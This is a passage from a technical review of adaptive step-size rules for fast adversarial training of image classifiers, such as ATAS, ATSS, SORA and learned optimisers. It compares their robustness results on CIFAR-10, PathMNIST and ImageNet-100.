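Kim and colleagues also checked whether the search works only by keeping perturbations small early in training. An untrained network misclassifies most images, so the average perturbation starts near zero and grows. They recorded this average for every epoch and used it as the budget for every image in ordinary random-start training. The network trained this way collapsed, so the benefit must depend on which images receive the smaller perturbations.

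The search had less favourable results in a shorter training run. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) used it with three checkpoints to train a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it had higher clean accuracy than random-start FGSM (88.8% against 84.0%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (37.1% against 43.0%). Training took nearly three times as long as with random-start FGSM, whereas Kim's group had measured an increase of 22%.

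The search did not prevent a collapse in harder settings. In the same rerun, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 1.1% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and to 0.03% on CIFAR-10 at 12/255. The checkpoints may have missed the vulnerable stretches, or the vulnerable points may have been in other directions, but the results do not show which.

### Smaller steps for images with larger gradients

Huang and colleagues propose ATAS (Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step size), which needs no search. It sets each image's step size according to its gradient norm, the Euclidean length of the loss gradient, and gives smaller steps to images with larger norms. They reason that a step of a given size changes the loss more for these images, so the network is more likely to fit the end point of the attack and leave the points before it vulnerable.

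To test this, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 without a collapse and recorded each training image's average gradient norm. They then trained a second network with a step size of 14/255, which made it collapse. The loss surface became distorted first for the 10% of images with the largest norms, where it peaked in the middle of the budget. It was less distorted for the 10% with the smallest norms.

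They also trained networks on parts of the dataset, keeping the number of weight updates the same. At a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, none collapsed. With longer steps, networks trained on the images with the largest gradient norms collapsed first. This is stronger evidence than the plots of the loss surface, because the experiment changed which images the network learned from. But it does not prove that the gradient norm itself is the cause. The cross-entropy loss has a small gradient when a network is confident and correct, so images with large norms also tend to be difficult.

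Using a smaller step for every image would also avoid a collapse, but it would weaken the attack. When the researchers increased a fixed step size, the loss under the single-step attack came closer to the loss under PGD-10, and robust accuracy rose until the network collapsed. ATAS tries to keep larger steps for the images where they don't lead to a collapse.

For each image, the method stores a moving average v of the squared gradient norm and updates it once per epoch:

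v ← β·v + (1 − β)·‖∇L‖₂²

α = γ / (c + √v)

The constant β determines how slowly v changes, γ scales all the steps, and c keeps α from growing without limit when the gradient is close to zero. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues set β = 0.5 and c = 0.01, and chose γ so that the largest possible step, γ/c, is 16/255.

If two images have had stable gradient norms of 0.005 and 0.05, the first gets a step of 0.16/(0.01 + 0.005) = 10.7 and the second gets 0.16/(0.01 + 0.05) = 2.7, in units of 1/255. The norms differ by a factor of ten but the steps by a factor of four, because the constant c = 0.01 is added to both norms. If the first image's norm suddenly rose to 0.05 and stayed there, its step would fall to 3.5/255 in that epoch and then approach 2.7/255. The rule needs no extra passes through the network, since the attack already computes the gradient.

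Huang's group first combined this rule with a random start on a Wide ResNet. Training did not collapse, even though the average step of 10.8/255 was larger than the fixed 8/255 it replaced. A shorter average step therefore cannot explain the improvement. Together with the control experiment by Kim's group, this result is good evidence that the distribution of step sizes among images matters, not just their average.

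### Starting from the previous epoch's perturbation

After a random start, a step as small as 2.7/255 leaves most of the perturbation as noise, and many pixel values cannot reach the edge of the budget in the direction of the gradient. The full version of ATAS therefore starts from the perturbation it found for the same image in the previous epoch. This idea comes from an earlier method called ATTA, as do the practices of applying the image's crops and flips to the stored perturbation and resetting it every few epochs.

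With this starting point, small steps can add up to a large perturbation. If a pixel value starts unperturbed and its gradient keeps the same sign, steps of 2.7/255 move it to the edge of an 8/255 budget in three epochs. ATAS then resembles a multi-step attack spread over several epochs, with a new gradient for each step.

Reusing the perturbation can also correct part of an error in direction, as repeated sign steps did in the two-pixel example, as long as the network does not change too much between epochs. This can also help when the step size is fixed.

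The comparison with ATTA shows how much the step rule adds to the starting point. These are accuracies under AutoAttack from Huang and colleagues, without early stopping:

| Dataset, network and budget | Random start, fixed step | ATTA, fixed step | ATAS | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 43.0% | 42.5% | 45.4% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 16/255 | 0.0% | 17.0% | 21.1% | 23.3% |
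| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, 8/255 | 0.0% | 46.8% | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 19.7% | 21.0% | 22.6% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet, 8/255 | 0.0% | 24.4% | 25.0% | 27.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, 2/255 | 33.3% | 36.1% | 37.3% | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 2/255 | 43.6% | 45.0% | 46.0% | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 30.1% | – |

ATAS has the highest accuracy of the single-step methods in every row. In the five rows with a figure for PGD-10 training, ATAS trails it by 0.4 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, ATAS trained a ResNet-18 in 18 minutes, compared with 13 for random-start FGSM and 74 for PGD-10. To limit memory use on ImageNet, Huang's group shrank each stored perturbation from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged it again before use.

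Where random-start training collapses, ATTA recovers most of the robustness without an adaptive step size. On the Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, ATTA reaches 46.8%, and the adaptive step in ATAS adds 1.9 points. Across the table, ATAS improves on ATTA by 0.6 to 4.1 points. These gains are useful but much smaller than the difference between ATAS and a collapsed network.

Even these gains may not come entirely from choosing the step separately for each image. Huang and colleagues state that ATAS and ATTA differ only in step size, but their ATTA baseline used a fixed step of 4/255, while ATAS averaged 9.3/255 in a comparison plot. ATTA also became more robust with longer steps until it collapsed, which in that plot had happened by 8/255. A fixed step between 4/255 and 8/255 might therefore have closed part of the gap. The first two columns of the table have a similar problem, because the random-start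 baseline used a step of 1.25 times the budget and so differs from ATTA in both starting point and step size.

Results with different constants suggest that ATAS does not depend on the exact form of its rule. Raising c makes the steps more equal. With c = 0.005, the step for a norm of 0.005 is 5.5 times as long as the step for a norm of 0.05, but with c = 0.04 it is only twice as long. Over this range of c, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 stayed between 45.0% and 45.5%. Changing the largest possible step from 12/255 to 20/255 had just as little effect.

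Huang and colleagues also prove a convergence bound that favours adaptive steps when gradient norms are very unequal. They assume that the loss is concave in the image, which is not true of deep networks. They also analyse a different update from the one in ATAS, in which the step size is multiplied by the gradient itself. Dividing the step size by the gradient norm in that update makes all images move about the same distance. ATAS uses the sign of the gradient, which already moves all images equally far for a given step size, so dividing by the norm makes the distances unequal. The theorem therefore doesn't justify ATAS's rule, and the evidence for that rule comes from the experiments.

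### Comparing the gradient with the noise

The third rule addresses another weakness of the random start: the noise and the attack step can partly cancel, which weakens the attack. *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. Plain FGSM had a success rate of 48.5%. With a random start and a step of 10/255, the average change per pixel value fell from 8/255 to 6.9/255, and the success rate fell to 45.1%.

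N-FGSM avoids this loss of strength, but Zhao's group thinks its perturbations are too large and that this lowers clean accuracy. Their method, ATSS, also removes the clipping, but it draws the noise from within the budget and adjusts the step size according to the similarity between the noise and the sign of the gradient.

The method computes two quantities for each image, the cosine C between the noise and the gradient's sign, and the Euclidean distance D between them, with the noise scaled to the range from −1 to 1. It standardises each by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and combines the results:

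s = (C − mean C) / std C − (D − mean D) / std D

α = (1 − β·s)·α₀

The constant α₀ is the standard step size, and β sets how much the step size changes with the similarity s. Noise more closely aligned with the attack direction gives a larger s and a shorter step. Zhao and colleagues use α₀ = 10/255 and β = 0.04. With these values, the step is 9.2/255 for an image with s = 2 and 10.8/255 for one with s = −2.

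The steps vary far less than in ATAS. Each of the two terms in s has a standard deviation of 1, so the standard deviation of s is at most 2, and that of the step is at most 0.8/255.

It is not obvious why such small changes should matter. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if the noise is unrelated to the sign of the gradient, the cosine between them has a standard deviation of only 0.018. In that case, the noise opposes the attack to nearly the same extent in every image. The cancellation varies mostly between pixel values, and a single step size for the whole image cannot correct that. Standardisation turns the tiny differences between images into visible differences in step size.

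The reported results are nevertheless better than those of other fast methods. These are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 60 epochs:

| Training method | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 82.3% | 46.0% | 42.6% | 21 |
| N-FGSM | 80.3% | 47.1% | 43.3% | 21 |
| GradAlign | 81.5% | 46.7% | 43.1% | 51 |
| ATSS | 81.8% | 48.5% | 44.7% | 22 |
| PGD-10 | 80.2% | 49.1% | 45.6% | 103 |

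ATSS is about one point less robust than PGD-10 training under AutoAttack and takes about a fifth of the time. It beats N-FGSM by 1.3 points in the same test and by 0.5 points on VGG19, another image classifier. Under PGD-10, it beats N-FGSM by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 points on Tiny ImageNet. Training did not collapse in 100-epoch runs on any of the three datasets. All the test attacks used a budget of 8/255, so it is unclear how the method performs at the larger budgets where random-start training usually fails.

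Setting β to zero gives every image the standard step, which separates the effect of the adaptive rule from that of the other changes. Accuracy under PGD-10 was then 46.6%, compared with 46.0% for ordinary random-start training with the same step size and 48.5% for the full method. Removing the clipping accounts for about 0.6 points of the improvement, and the step rule for about 2. The gain from removing the clipping is surprisingly small, since Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli gained four points from the same change.

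The 2.0-point difference is larger than the usual variation between runs of a similar method, N-FGSM, for which de Jorge and colleagues report standard deviations in robust accuracy of at most 0.65 points at each of eight budgets. But Zhao and colleagues chose β and α₀ by comparing the same accuracies they report as results, which favours their method, and they give no error bars.

Another ablation tests whether the rule needs both measures of similarity. Accuracy under PGD-10 was 47.4% with the cosine alone and 47.5% with the distance alone. Zhao's group takes this as evidence that the two contribute different information. However, the noise vectors all have almost the same length, as do the sign vectors, so the distance between them depends almost entirely on the angle. Removing one term is therefore nearly the same as halving β. With both terms and β = 0.02, accuracy was 47.8%, close to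 the results for either term alone. The ablation is better evidence about the best value of β than about the benefit of combining the two measures.

The useful range of settings is narrow. Accuracy under PGD-10 rises from 45.9% at α₀ = 7/255 to 48.5% at 10/255, but collapses to 0.01% at 12/255. Raising β to 0.20 also causes a collapse, to 0.7%. At that value, the step's standard deviation can reach 4/255, so some images receive steps well above 12/255. ATAS can give steps of up to 16/255 without a collapse, but only to images with small gradients. The similarity rule ignores how steep the loss is, so it can give a long step to an image that is likely to cause a collapse.

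Teymourian and colleagues question whether the step size needs to differ between images. They argue that a collapse destroys robustness on all images at once, not only on a few outliers, so the correction should also be global. Their method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate one upper limit on the step size for all images.

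## Choosing the step size from the curvature of the loss

SORA (short for "second-order adaptive"), the method of Teymourian and colleagues, follows the sign of the gradient like the methods in the previous section, but it also tries to estimate where along that direction the loss stops rising. It bases its shared step limit on the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes along the attack direction. It recalculates this limit after every batch, the group of images used for a single weight update.

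### Resistance at some sizes and failure at others

Teymourian's group began with a network that had collapsed during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They tested it with perturbations of several sizes and did the same for a network trained with SORA:

| Perturbation size | Collapsed network, FGSM | Collapsed network, PGD | SORA network, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2% | 0.2% | 69.4% |
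| 5/255 | 91.3% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| 9/255 | 58.1% | 0.0% | 51.8% |
| 13/255 | 49.3% | 0.1% | 40.4% |
| 17/255 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 32.9% |

The SORA network's accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation grows. The collapsed network does far better against FGSM at 5/255 than at 3/255, although PGD shows that it has no robustness at any of these sizes. The researchers call this pattern epsilon overfitting, after the symbol for the budget. They also found it on other datasets, and the accuracy peak moved to larger perturbations when they trained with a larger budget.

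Kim's group had already described the same kind of fault, calling it decision boundary distortion. Teymourian's group explains that if the training perturbations are large, fixed in size and similar in direction, the network can lower the loss in just the narrow regions they reach and leave the rest of the perturbation budget unprotected.

The researchers also suggest that a network can memorise the exact training budget, but the results fit this only loosely. Three FGSM-trained networks averaged 69.7% accuracy at 8/255, the size used in training, well below their 91.3% at 5/255.

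Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that short steps became the most effective only after the network had lost its robustness. According to Teymourian and colleagues, the loss surface starts to bend a few weight updates before robustness collapses, when the network still classifies the affected region correctly. A search for misclassified points, like the one Kim's group used, would find nothing then, but a measure of curvature could already change.

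### The best step on a quadratic loss

Let g be the gradient at the start of the attack step and p its sign. If the loss is quadratic along p, then after a step of size α it is

L(x + αp) = L(x) + α·‖g‖₁ + ½·α²·c

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g, which equals the slope along p at the start. The number c is the curvature along p. When c is negative, the loss peaks where the slope ‖g‖₁ + αc reaches zero:

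α* = −‖g‖₁ / c

Calculating c from the full matrix of second derivatives would be far too slow, but two gradients are enough. Let g′ be the gradient at the end of a trial step α. The slope along p at that point is p·g′ = ‖g‖₁ + αc. Solving for c and substituting the result gives

α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

The ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ is the slope at the end of the trial step divided by the slope at the start. If the slope has halved, the peak is twice as far from the starting point as the end of the trial step. A ratio of zero means the step ended at the peak, and a negative ratio means it overshot. If the ratio is 1 or more, the quadratic has no peak ahead, and SORA uses the largest step it allows.

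In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradient is (1, 0.2) at the start and (−2, 0.2) after a unit step in both coordinates. The slope along p changes from 1.2 to −1.8, a ratio of −1.5, so the best step is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. With a trial step of 0.1, the slope changes to 0.9, the ratio is 0.75, and the best step is again 0.1/(1 − 0.75) = 0.4. The formula therefore finds the best step length exactly, but it does not correct the error in direction.

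The formula's step size can be badly wrong if the loss is not quadratic. Suppose the slope at distance t along p is cos(2πt). At t = 1, the loss and the slope are both back to their starting values, so a unit trial step gives a ratio of 1. The formula then gives the largest possible step, even though the loss peaks at t = 0.25. The rise and fall of accuracy in the table suggests that a collapsed network's loss can be similarly uneven. The method therefore has to shorten the step before the distortion becomes severe.

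### Curvature without extra computation

Single-step training already computes g for the attack. To update the weights, it then backpropagates the loss on the perturbed image back through the layers. Continuing this calculation to the perturbed image itself gives g′ with almost no extra computation, so SORA needs no more passes through the network than FGSM training.

However, g′ becomes available only after the attack step, too late to correct that step. SORA uses it for the next batch instead. The researchers argue that this is reasonable because one update changes the weights only slightly and all batches come from the same dataset. They also smooth the estimate over time:

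v ← (1 − β)·v + β·(p·g′/‖g‖₁)

α* = α₀ / (1 − v), up to a maximum of α_max

All experiments use β = 0.05 and α₀ = 0.02 (5.1/255). The maximum α_max is twice the budget, or 16/255 for a budget of 8/255. With these values, the limit stays at its maximum until v falls below about 0.68. If the ratio suddenly dropped from 0.95 to zero and stayed there, the limit would begin to fall after seven batches.

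SORA draws a separate step for each colour channel of each pixel, uniformly between zero and α*. It also adds random noise within the budget before taking the step and, like N-FGSM, does not clip the result to the budget. When α* is 16/255, the average step is 8/255, but a single value can change by up to 24/255. If the noise is unrelated to the gradient's sign, the root-mean-square change is 10.3/255, compared with 12.2/255 for N-FGSM.

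### An early warning of collapse

The same two gradients also give a warning measure, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign (short for "perturbation alignment"). It is the cosine between g and g′. In the two-pixel example it is above 0.99 after a step of 0.1 and −0.96 after a unit step. GradAlign compares gradients in a similar way but uses a random point within the budget, whereas PertAlign uses the end of the attack step. For small steps,

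1 − PertAlign ≈ ½·α²·‖h‖₂² / ‖g‖₂²

where h is the change in the gradient per unit of step size, counting only the part at right angles to g.

PertAlign therefore measures how far the gradient turns, not how much it shrinks. For example, if changing a single pixel value by t changes the loss by t − 0.45t², the slope falls from 1 to 0.1 after a unit step. The peak is then close, but the gradient still has the same sign, so PertAlign is still 1. In a conference talk, Teymourian and colleagues said that SORA lengthens the step when PertAlign is high and shortens it when PertAlign is low. But the algorithm itself uses the slope ratio, which is 0.1 here and correctly indicates that little room is left. Their version for Euclidean budgets multiplies PertAlign by ‖g′‖₂/‖g‖₂ to account for the shrinkage.

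In one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches (an eighth of an epoch) before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Wong's group tested for collapse only at the end of each epoch, so it could have missed a warning this short, but SORA updates its step limit often enough to respond.

Teymourian and colleagues claim that PertAlign gives an earlier warning than other measures, but their detailed account of the run supports this only in part. GradAlign's measure began to fall at the same batch that PertAlign reacted, and ELLE, which measures how far the loss departs from a straight line, also reacted then. Only the number of abnormal adversarial examples and the difference between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images reacted later. Lin's group, training with a larger budget, had seen a few abnormal examples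 well before the collapse, so the order of the signals may depend on the set-up. PertAlign's clearest advantage over GradAlign and ELLE is that it needs no extra passes through the network.

The researchers report that PertAlign fell to nearly zero whenever a network collapsed. In one run it fell, recovered and fell again as the network lost its robustness, regained it and then lost it permanently. But they do not propose a threshold at which PertAlign should trigger a warning of collapse, or count false alarms. A threshold that works across architectures might be hard to find, because PertAlign stayed close to 1 for vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) but could fall to about 0.7 for ResNets. The researchers suggest using PertAlign to decide when training should switch temporarily to PGD, but they did not test this.

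### Results on two harder datasets

CIFAR-10 is a weak test of SORA because several single-step methods avoid collapse there at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The main comparison instead uses PathMNIST, which contains small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and ImageNet-100, which contains larger photographs from 100 of ImageNet's classes. All the networks are PreActResNet-18s, a variant of ResNet-18, and the budget is again 8/255. The third row shows results for N-FGSM combined with Lin's group's penalty on abnormal examples.

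| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| Abnormal-example penalty | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

On PathMNIST, SORA kept its robustness while the other three methods lost nearly all of theirs. These figures are averages over three runs, and SORA's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

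The ImageNet-100 results come from a single run with 5,000 test images, so SORA's 1.4-point lead over the abnormal-example penalty could be chance. Its 7.9-point lead over N-FGSM in clean accuracy is much less likely to be chance.

This comparison leaves out the strongest alternatives on PathMNIST. Training with ELLE as a penalty reached 34.6% under AutoAttack, which is within the variation between SORA's runs, though it took twice as long and used three times as much memory. PGD-2 reached 40.8% with roughly one and a half times the computation. The researchers accept that multi-step training may be the better choice when computing resources are not a major concern.

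They also claim that SORA is the only fast method that matches or surpasses the best results in every setting, but there are exceptions. With a Wide ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, for example, SORA reached 14.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 16.6%.

### Which parts of the method matter

To find out what prevented the collapse on PathMNIST, the researchers removed or changed one part of SORA at a time:

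| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SORA | 84.69% | 45.56% |
| Without random sampling of steps | 85.67% | 45.35% |
| With the step size clamped | 86.82% | 34.08% |
| Without the optimal step | 89.93% | 17.23% |

Removing the curvature rule lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by 28 points. The true drop may be larger, because PGD-10 is unreliable on this dataset. N-FGSM scored 18.84% under PGD-10, about the same as a network that gave every test image the most common label (18.64%), but only 1.90% under AutoAttack.

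Removing random sampling lowered robust accuracy by only 0.21 points, much less than the standard deviation of 1.66 points between runs of full SORA. This fits poorly with the theory of epsilon overfitting, according to which varied perturbations are essential. Teymourian's group also uses the theory to explain N-FGSM, whose large noise makes the training perturbations more diverse.

The sampling may matter so little because it hardly changes how far an image moves along the attack direction. A PathMNIST image has 2,352 colour values, and the average of that many random steps is almost always close to α*/2, with a standard deviation of about 1% of that average. The sampling does change the direction of the step, turning it about 30 degrees away from the gradient's sign.

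The ablation gives good evidence for controlling the step size and almost none for sampling it, but it does not prove that variety is useless. The version without sampling still had a random start, and its average step was twice as long for the same limit α*. A cleaner test would keep the average step constant and remove both kinds of randomness.

On CIFAR-10, the curvature rule kept α* at its maximum of 16/255 for all but a few early batches. SORA then works like a noise method with fixed settings, with less noise than N-FGSM but a longer maximum step. Their results under AutoAttack are almost the same, 43.8% for SORA and 44.0% for N-FGSM. SORA's success on CIFAR-10 therefore shows that the rule leaves the attack strong when the loss is close to linear, but it is not evidence that adapting the step size helps.

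A search over SORA's settings confirms this. On CIFAR-10, with the other settings at their standard values, changing α₀ from 0.01 to 0.05 moved accuracy under PGD-10 by less than half a point. Raising the maximum step from 12/255 to 20/255 had a much larger effect, with the usual trade-off from a stronger attack: robust accuracy rose from 45.7% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 75.9%.

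### The fixed numerator

To make the estimate more stable, SORA replaces the trial step α in the numerator of the best-step formula with a constant α₀. Teymourian and colleagues state that the proof remains valid as long as α₀ is small, but the substitution changes the computed step size when α differs from α₀. In the two-pixel example with α₀ = 0.1, a trial step of 0.1 still gives the correct 0.4, but a unit trial step gives 0.1/2.5 = 0.04, a tenth of the best length.

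During training, each limit also determines the next trial step, so the error partly corrects itself. Suppose the loss is quadratic and its best step has a constant size A. The average trial step is α*/2, so the slope ratio averages 1 − α*/(2A). Putting this into SORA's rule shows that the limit settles at

α* = √(2·A·α₀)

unless it reaches the maximum first. With α₀ at 5.1/255, the average step is 3.2/255 if the best step is 4/255, and 6.4/255 if the best step is 16/255. When the best step becomes four times as long, SORA's step only doubles. The method therefore adjusts the step in the right direction, but it does not reach the optimal length from the derivation, and α₀ becomes a setting that needs tuning.

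On PathMNIST, accuracy under PGD-10 depended strongly on α₀. With the standard β and maximum step, it was 44.0% for α₀ = 0.01, 45.6% for 0.02 and 19.9% for 0.05. At 0.05, the limit starts to fall only once v is below 0.2, when the slope has already shrunk by four fifths.

The highest accuracy in the PathMNIST search, 46.9%, came with a maximum step of 12/255 and an α₀ of 0.05. The rule could hardly affect the step size with these settings, because the limit would have fallen only if v had become negative. Two other values of β with the same settings gave 40.4% and 45.2%. These are single runs, but they suggest that a lower fixed limit, which the ablation does not test, might prevent the collapse on PathMNIST without any curvature estimate.

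On CIFAR-10, lowering the maximum step size from 16/255 to 12/255 reduced accuracy under PGD-10 by about three points. The best argument for the adaptive rule is that it allows long steps on CIFAR-10 and shortens them on PathMNIST, so the user does not have to know in advance which step size each dataset needs.

### The settings of the other methods

In their paper's summary, Teymourian and colleagues present SORA's single set of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) as essential for fast adversarial training. The comparison on PathMNIST was not entirely even, though, because they used PathMNIST itself to choose SORA's α₀ and β, while the other methods mostly kept the settings their authors had recommended for other datasets.

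The group replies that a method is no longer fast if it needs several training runs to find good settings, because a user could spend the same time on PGD training. They say they spent at least as much time tuning many of the other methods as they spent on SORA. They also searched for better settings on PathMNIST, again measuring robustness with PGD-10:

| Method | Recommended settings | Best result found |
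|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 0.8% | 8.7% |
| N-FGSM | 18.8% | 37.1% |
| Abnormal-example penalty | 23.8% | 32.6% |
| ELLE | 40.5% | 44.2% |

SORA averaged 43.6% in the same test. Tuning nearly doubled N-FGSM's result, so much of its deficit on PathMNIST came from its settings. The best version halved the attack step, which also suggests that the recommended step was too long for this dataset. But the same change lowered N-FGSM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%, which supports the group's point that no single setting suited both datasets.

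The argument is weaker against ELLE. With a penalty weight of 4,000, ELLE reached 43.1% on PathMNIST and lost only 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 compared with its recommended weight. This suggests that its good settings for the two datasets overlap, although the researchers claim they do not. ELLE does need more computation than SORA, and it is less accurate on CIFAR-10, where it reached 44.3% with this weight and SORA reached 48.6%.

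Datasets on which nobody tuned SORA are a fairer test of its fixed settings. The researchers report first-run results for ImageNet-100, Tiny ImageNet and TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images tested at 3/255. With a PreActResNet-18 on TissueMNIST, SORA reached 47.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.2% for N-FGSM, while SORA's clean accuracy was 1.4 points higher. On these datasets SORA did not collapse, but its advantage over N-FGSM was more consistent in clean accuracy than in robustness.

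## Adapting step size and attack strength in multi-step training

SORA and the per-image rules before it set the length of a single attack step. PGD computes a new gradient after every step, so it can correct its direction, but it still needs a step size. The effect of that choice is large when PGD takes five sign steps on the earlier two-pixel loss, d₁ + 0.2·d₂ − 1.5·d₁². Steps of 0.25 raise the loss by 0.356, close to the maximum of 0.367. Steps of 0.05 are too short and raise it by only 0.206. Steps of 1 make the first pixel value alternate between 0 and 1. The fifth step ends at (1, 1), where FGSM ended, and the loss is 0.3 lower than at the start.

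Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, found that robustness on CIFAR-10 depended similarly on step size. They trained networks at a budget of 8/255 with 20-step attacks that differed only in step size. Steps of 2/255 and 4/255 gave the most robust networks. Steps of 1/255 gave the least robust network, although 20 such steps can cross the full range from −8/255 to +8/255. The number of steps mattered much less. With a step size of 1.3/255, attacks of 10 to 40 steps produced about equally robust networks.

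Extra steps help when there are few to begin with. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that robust accuracy rose by 2.59 points when the training attack went from 4 steps to 8, by 0.75 points from 8 to 10, and by 0.51 points from 10 to 16. The gain per added step fell from about 0.65 points to less than 0.1. The step size in these runs also shrank as the number of steps grew, to a minimum of about 1.8/255.

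### Line search

A standard way to choose a step length in optimisation is backtracking line search, which tries a long step and shortens it until the result is good enough. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, built it into PGD. With g for the gradient at the current point, the search halves α until

L(x + αg) ≥ L(x) + c·α·‖g‖₂²

The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by α·‖g‖₂². Since c is 0.0001, the loss only has to rise by a ten-thousandth of that amount. The search therefore rejects steps that lower the loss and accepts almost any step that raises it.

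In the two-pixel example, the first gradient is (1, 0.2). A step with α = 1 lowers the loss by 0.46, so the search rejects it. With α = 0.5 the loss rises by 0.145 and the search stops, although the best step length in this direction would have raised it by 0.18. Line search prevents steps that overshoot and make the image easier to classify, but it does not search for the step length that raises the loss most.

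Xiong and Hsieh tested it on MNIST with ten-step attacks:

| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under PGD with line search |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.33% | 86.09% |
| PGD with line search | 88.71% | 88.00% |

The network trained with ordinary PGD lost 1.24 points when line search was added to the attack, so the fixed-step attack had overstated its robustness. Training with line search improved robustness by 1.4 points under the fixed-step attack and by 1.9 points under the stronger line-search attack. This suggests that the improvement is real, because a network that only misled PGD should lose its advantage when the attack improves.

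The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one dataset, without error bars, and Xiong and Hsieh did not try other fixed step sizes, one of which might have worked as well. In another MNIST experiment in the paper, which used a different network, ordinary PGD training reached 94.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD, so the set-up evidently matters far more than the line search. Xiong and Hsieh also consider line search impractical for training because each candidate step requires another evaluation of the loss.

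### Halving the step when progress stalls

Auto-PGD, the attack by Croce and Hein that forms part of AutoAttack, adjusts its step size based on the steps it has already taken, so it needs no trial steps. It halves the step size when progress stalls, for example when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss.

The two-pixel example shows why this works. With steps of 0.25, the second pixel value soon reaches its limit of 1 and the first alternates between 0.25 and 0.5. Only every other step then raises the loss, which is below the three-quarters mark, so the rule halves the step to 0.125. From the best point so far, the next step reaches (0.375, 1) and a gain of 0.364. Another halving leads to (0.3125, 1) and 0.366. (This leaves out Auto-PGD's momentum, a term that carries part of the previous step into the next one.)

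In Croce and Hein's tests on already trained networks, Auto-PGD outperformed PGD with several fixed step sizes, both with and without momentum, and adapted to the number of iterations available. PGD without momentum did especially badly on MNIST. However, Auto-PGD's rule for adjusting the step size depends on a history of earlier steps, and a training attack of ten steps or fewer provides little of it.

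Tao and colleagues also use past steps, but they adapt the step for each pixel value separately. They divide each entry of the gradient by a running average of its past size instead of taking its sign, and the overall step shrinks with the number of iterations. They argue that this restores the convergence guarantee that sign steps lack. Their method, too, is for attacking already trained networks.

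### A learned optimiser

Xiong and Hsieh wanted the benefit of line search without the extra computation, so they trained a second, very small network to choose the steps. They argue that the inner maximisation suits a learned method unusually well because all the training images share the same loss and classifier, so the optimiser only has to work on this one family of problems.

The small network is recurrent, which means that it keeps an internal state h from one step to the next. It treats every pixel value separately. At each step it takes in that value's gradient g and puts out a change to the pixel value:

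change = tanh(V·h)

new h = tanh(U·g + W·h)

V, U and W contain 120 learned weights in total. Xiong and Hsieh left out the constant terms that such networks normally have, because a constant would keep pushing the image away from a maximum even when the gradient is zero. The optimiser trains alongside the classifier, and its objective is the sum of the losses after each of ten steps, with more weight on later steps.

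Because each pixel value gets its own step, the learned optimiser can correct errors in the step's direction as well as its length. Its attacks were stronger than PGD's over the same number of steps, especially in the early steps. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, accuracy was 42.3% under ten-step PGD, 41.1% under ten steps of the learned optimiser, and 40.8% under 100-step PGD. Switching from ten-step PGD to the learned optimiser therefore reduced accuracy by about four fifths as much as running PGD for 90 more steps.

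The effect on training was smaller. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the strongest of the attacks that Xiong and Hsieh tried:

| Network and training loss | PGD steps | Learned steps |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, standard | 40.8% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16, TRADES | 45.9% | 47.2% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 45.1% | 46.0% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 52.7% | 54.1% |

Each figure is the lowest of five runs. Clean accuracy hardly changed with the standard loss but fell by 1.7 points for the Wide ResNet trained with TRADES. Under attacks computed on a separately trained robust network, the two VGG-16 networks were still ahead by 0.6 and 1.7 points, so masked gradients are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

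Training with the learned optimiser took about twice as long, and the extra time could instead have gone to more PGD steps. Xiong and Hsieh did not compare the two options. Wang's group gained almost nothing beyond ten steps, so the learned optimiser may well be the better use of the time, but the two groups used different networks.

### Reading the number of steps from the perturbation

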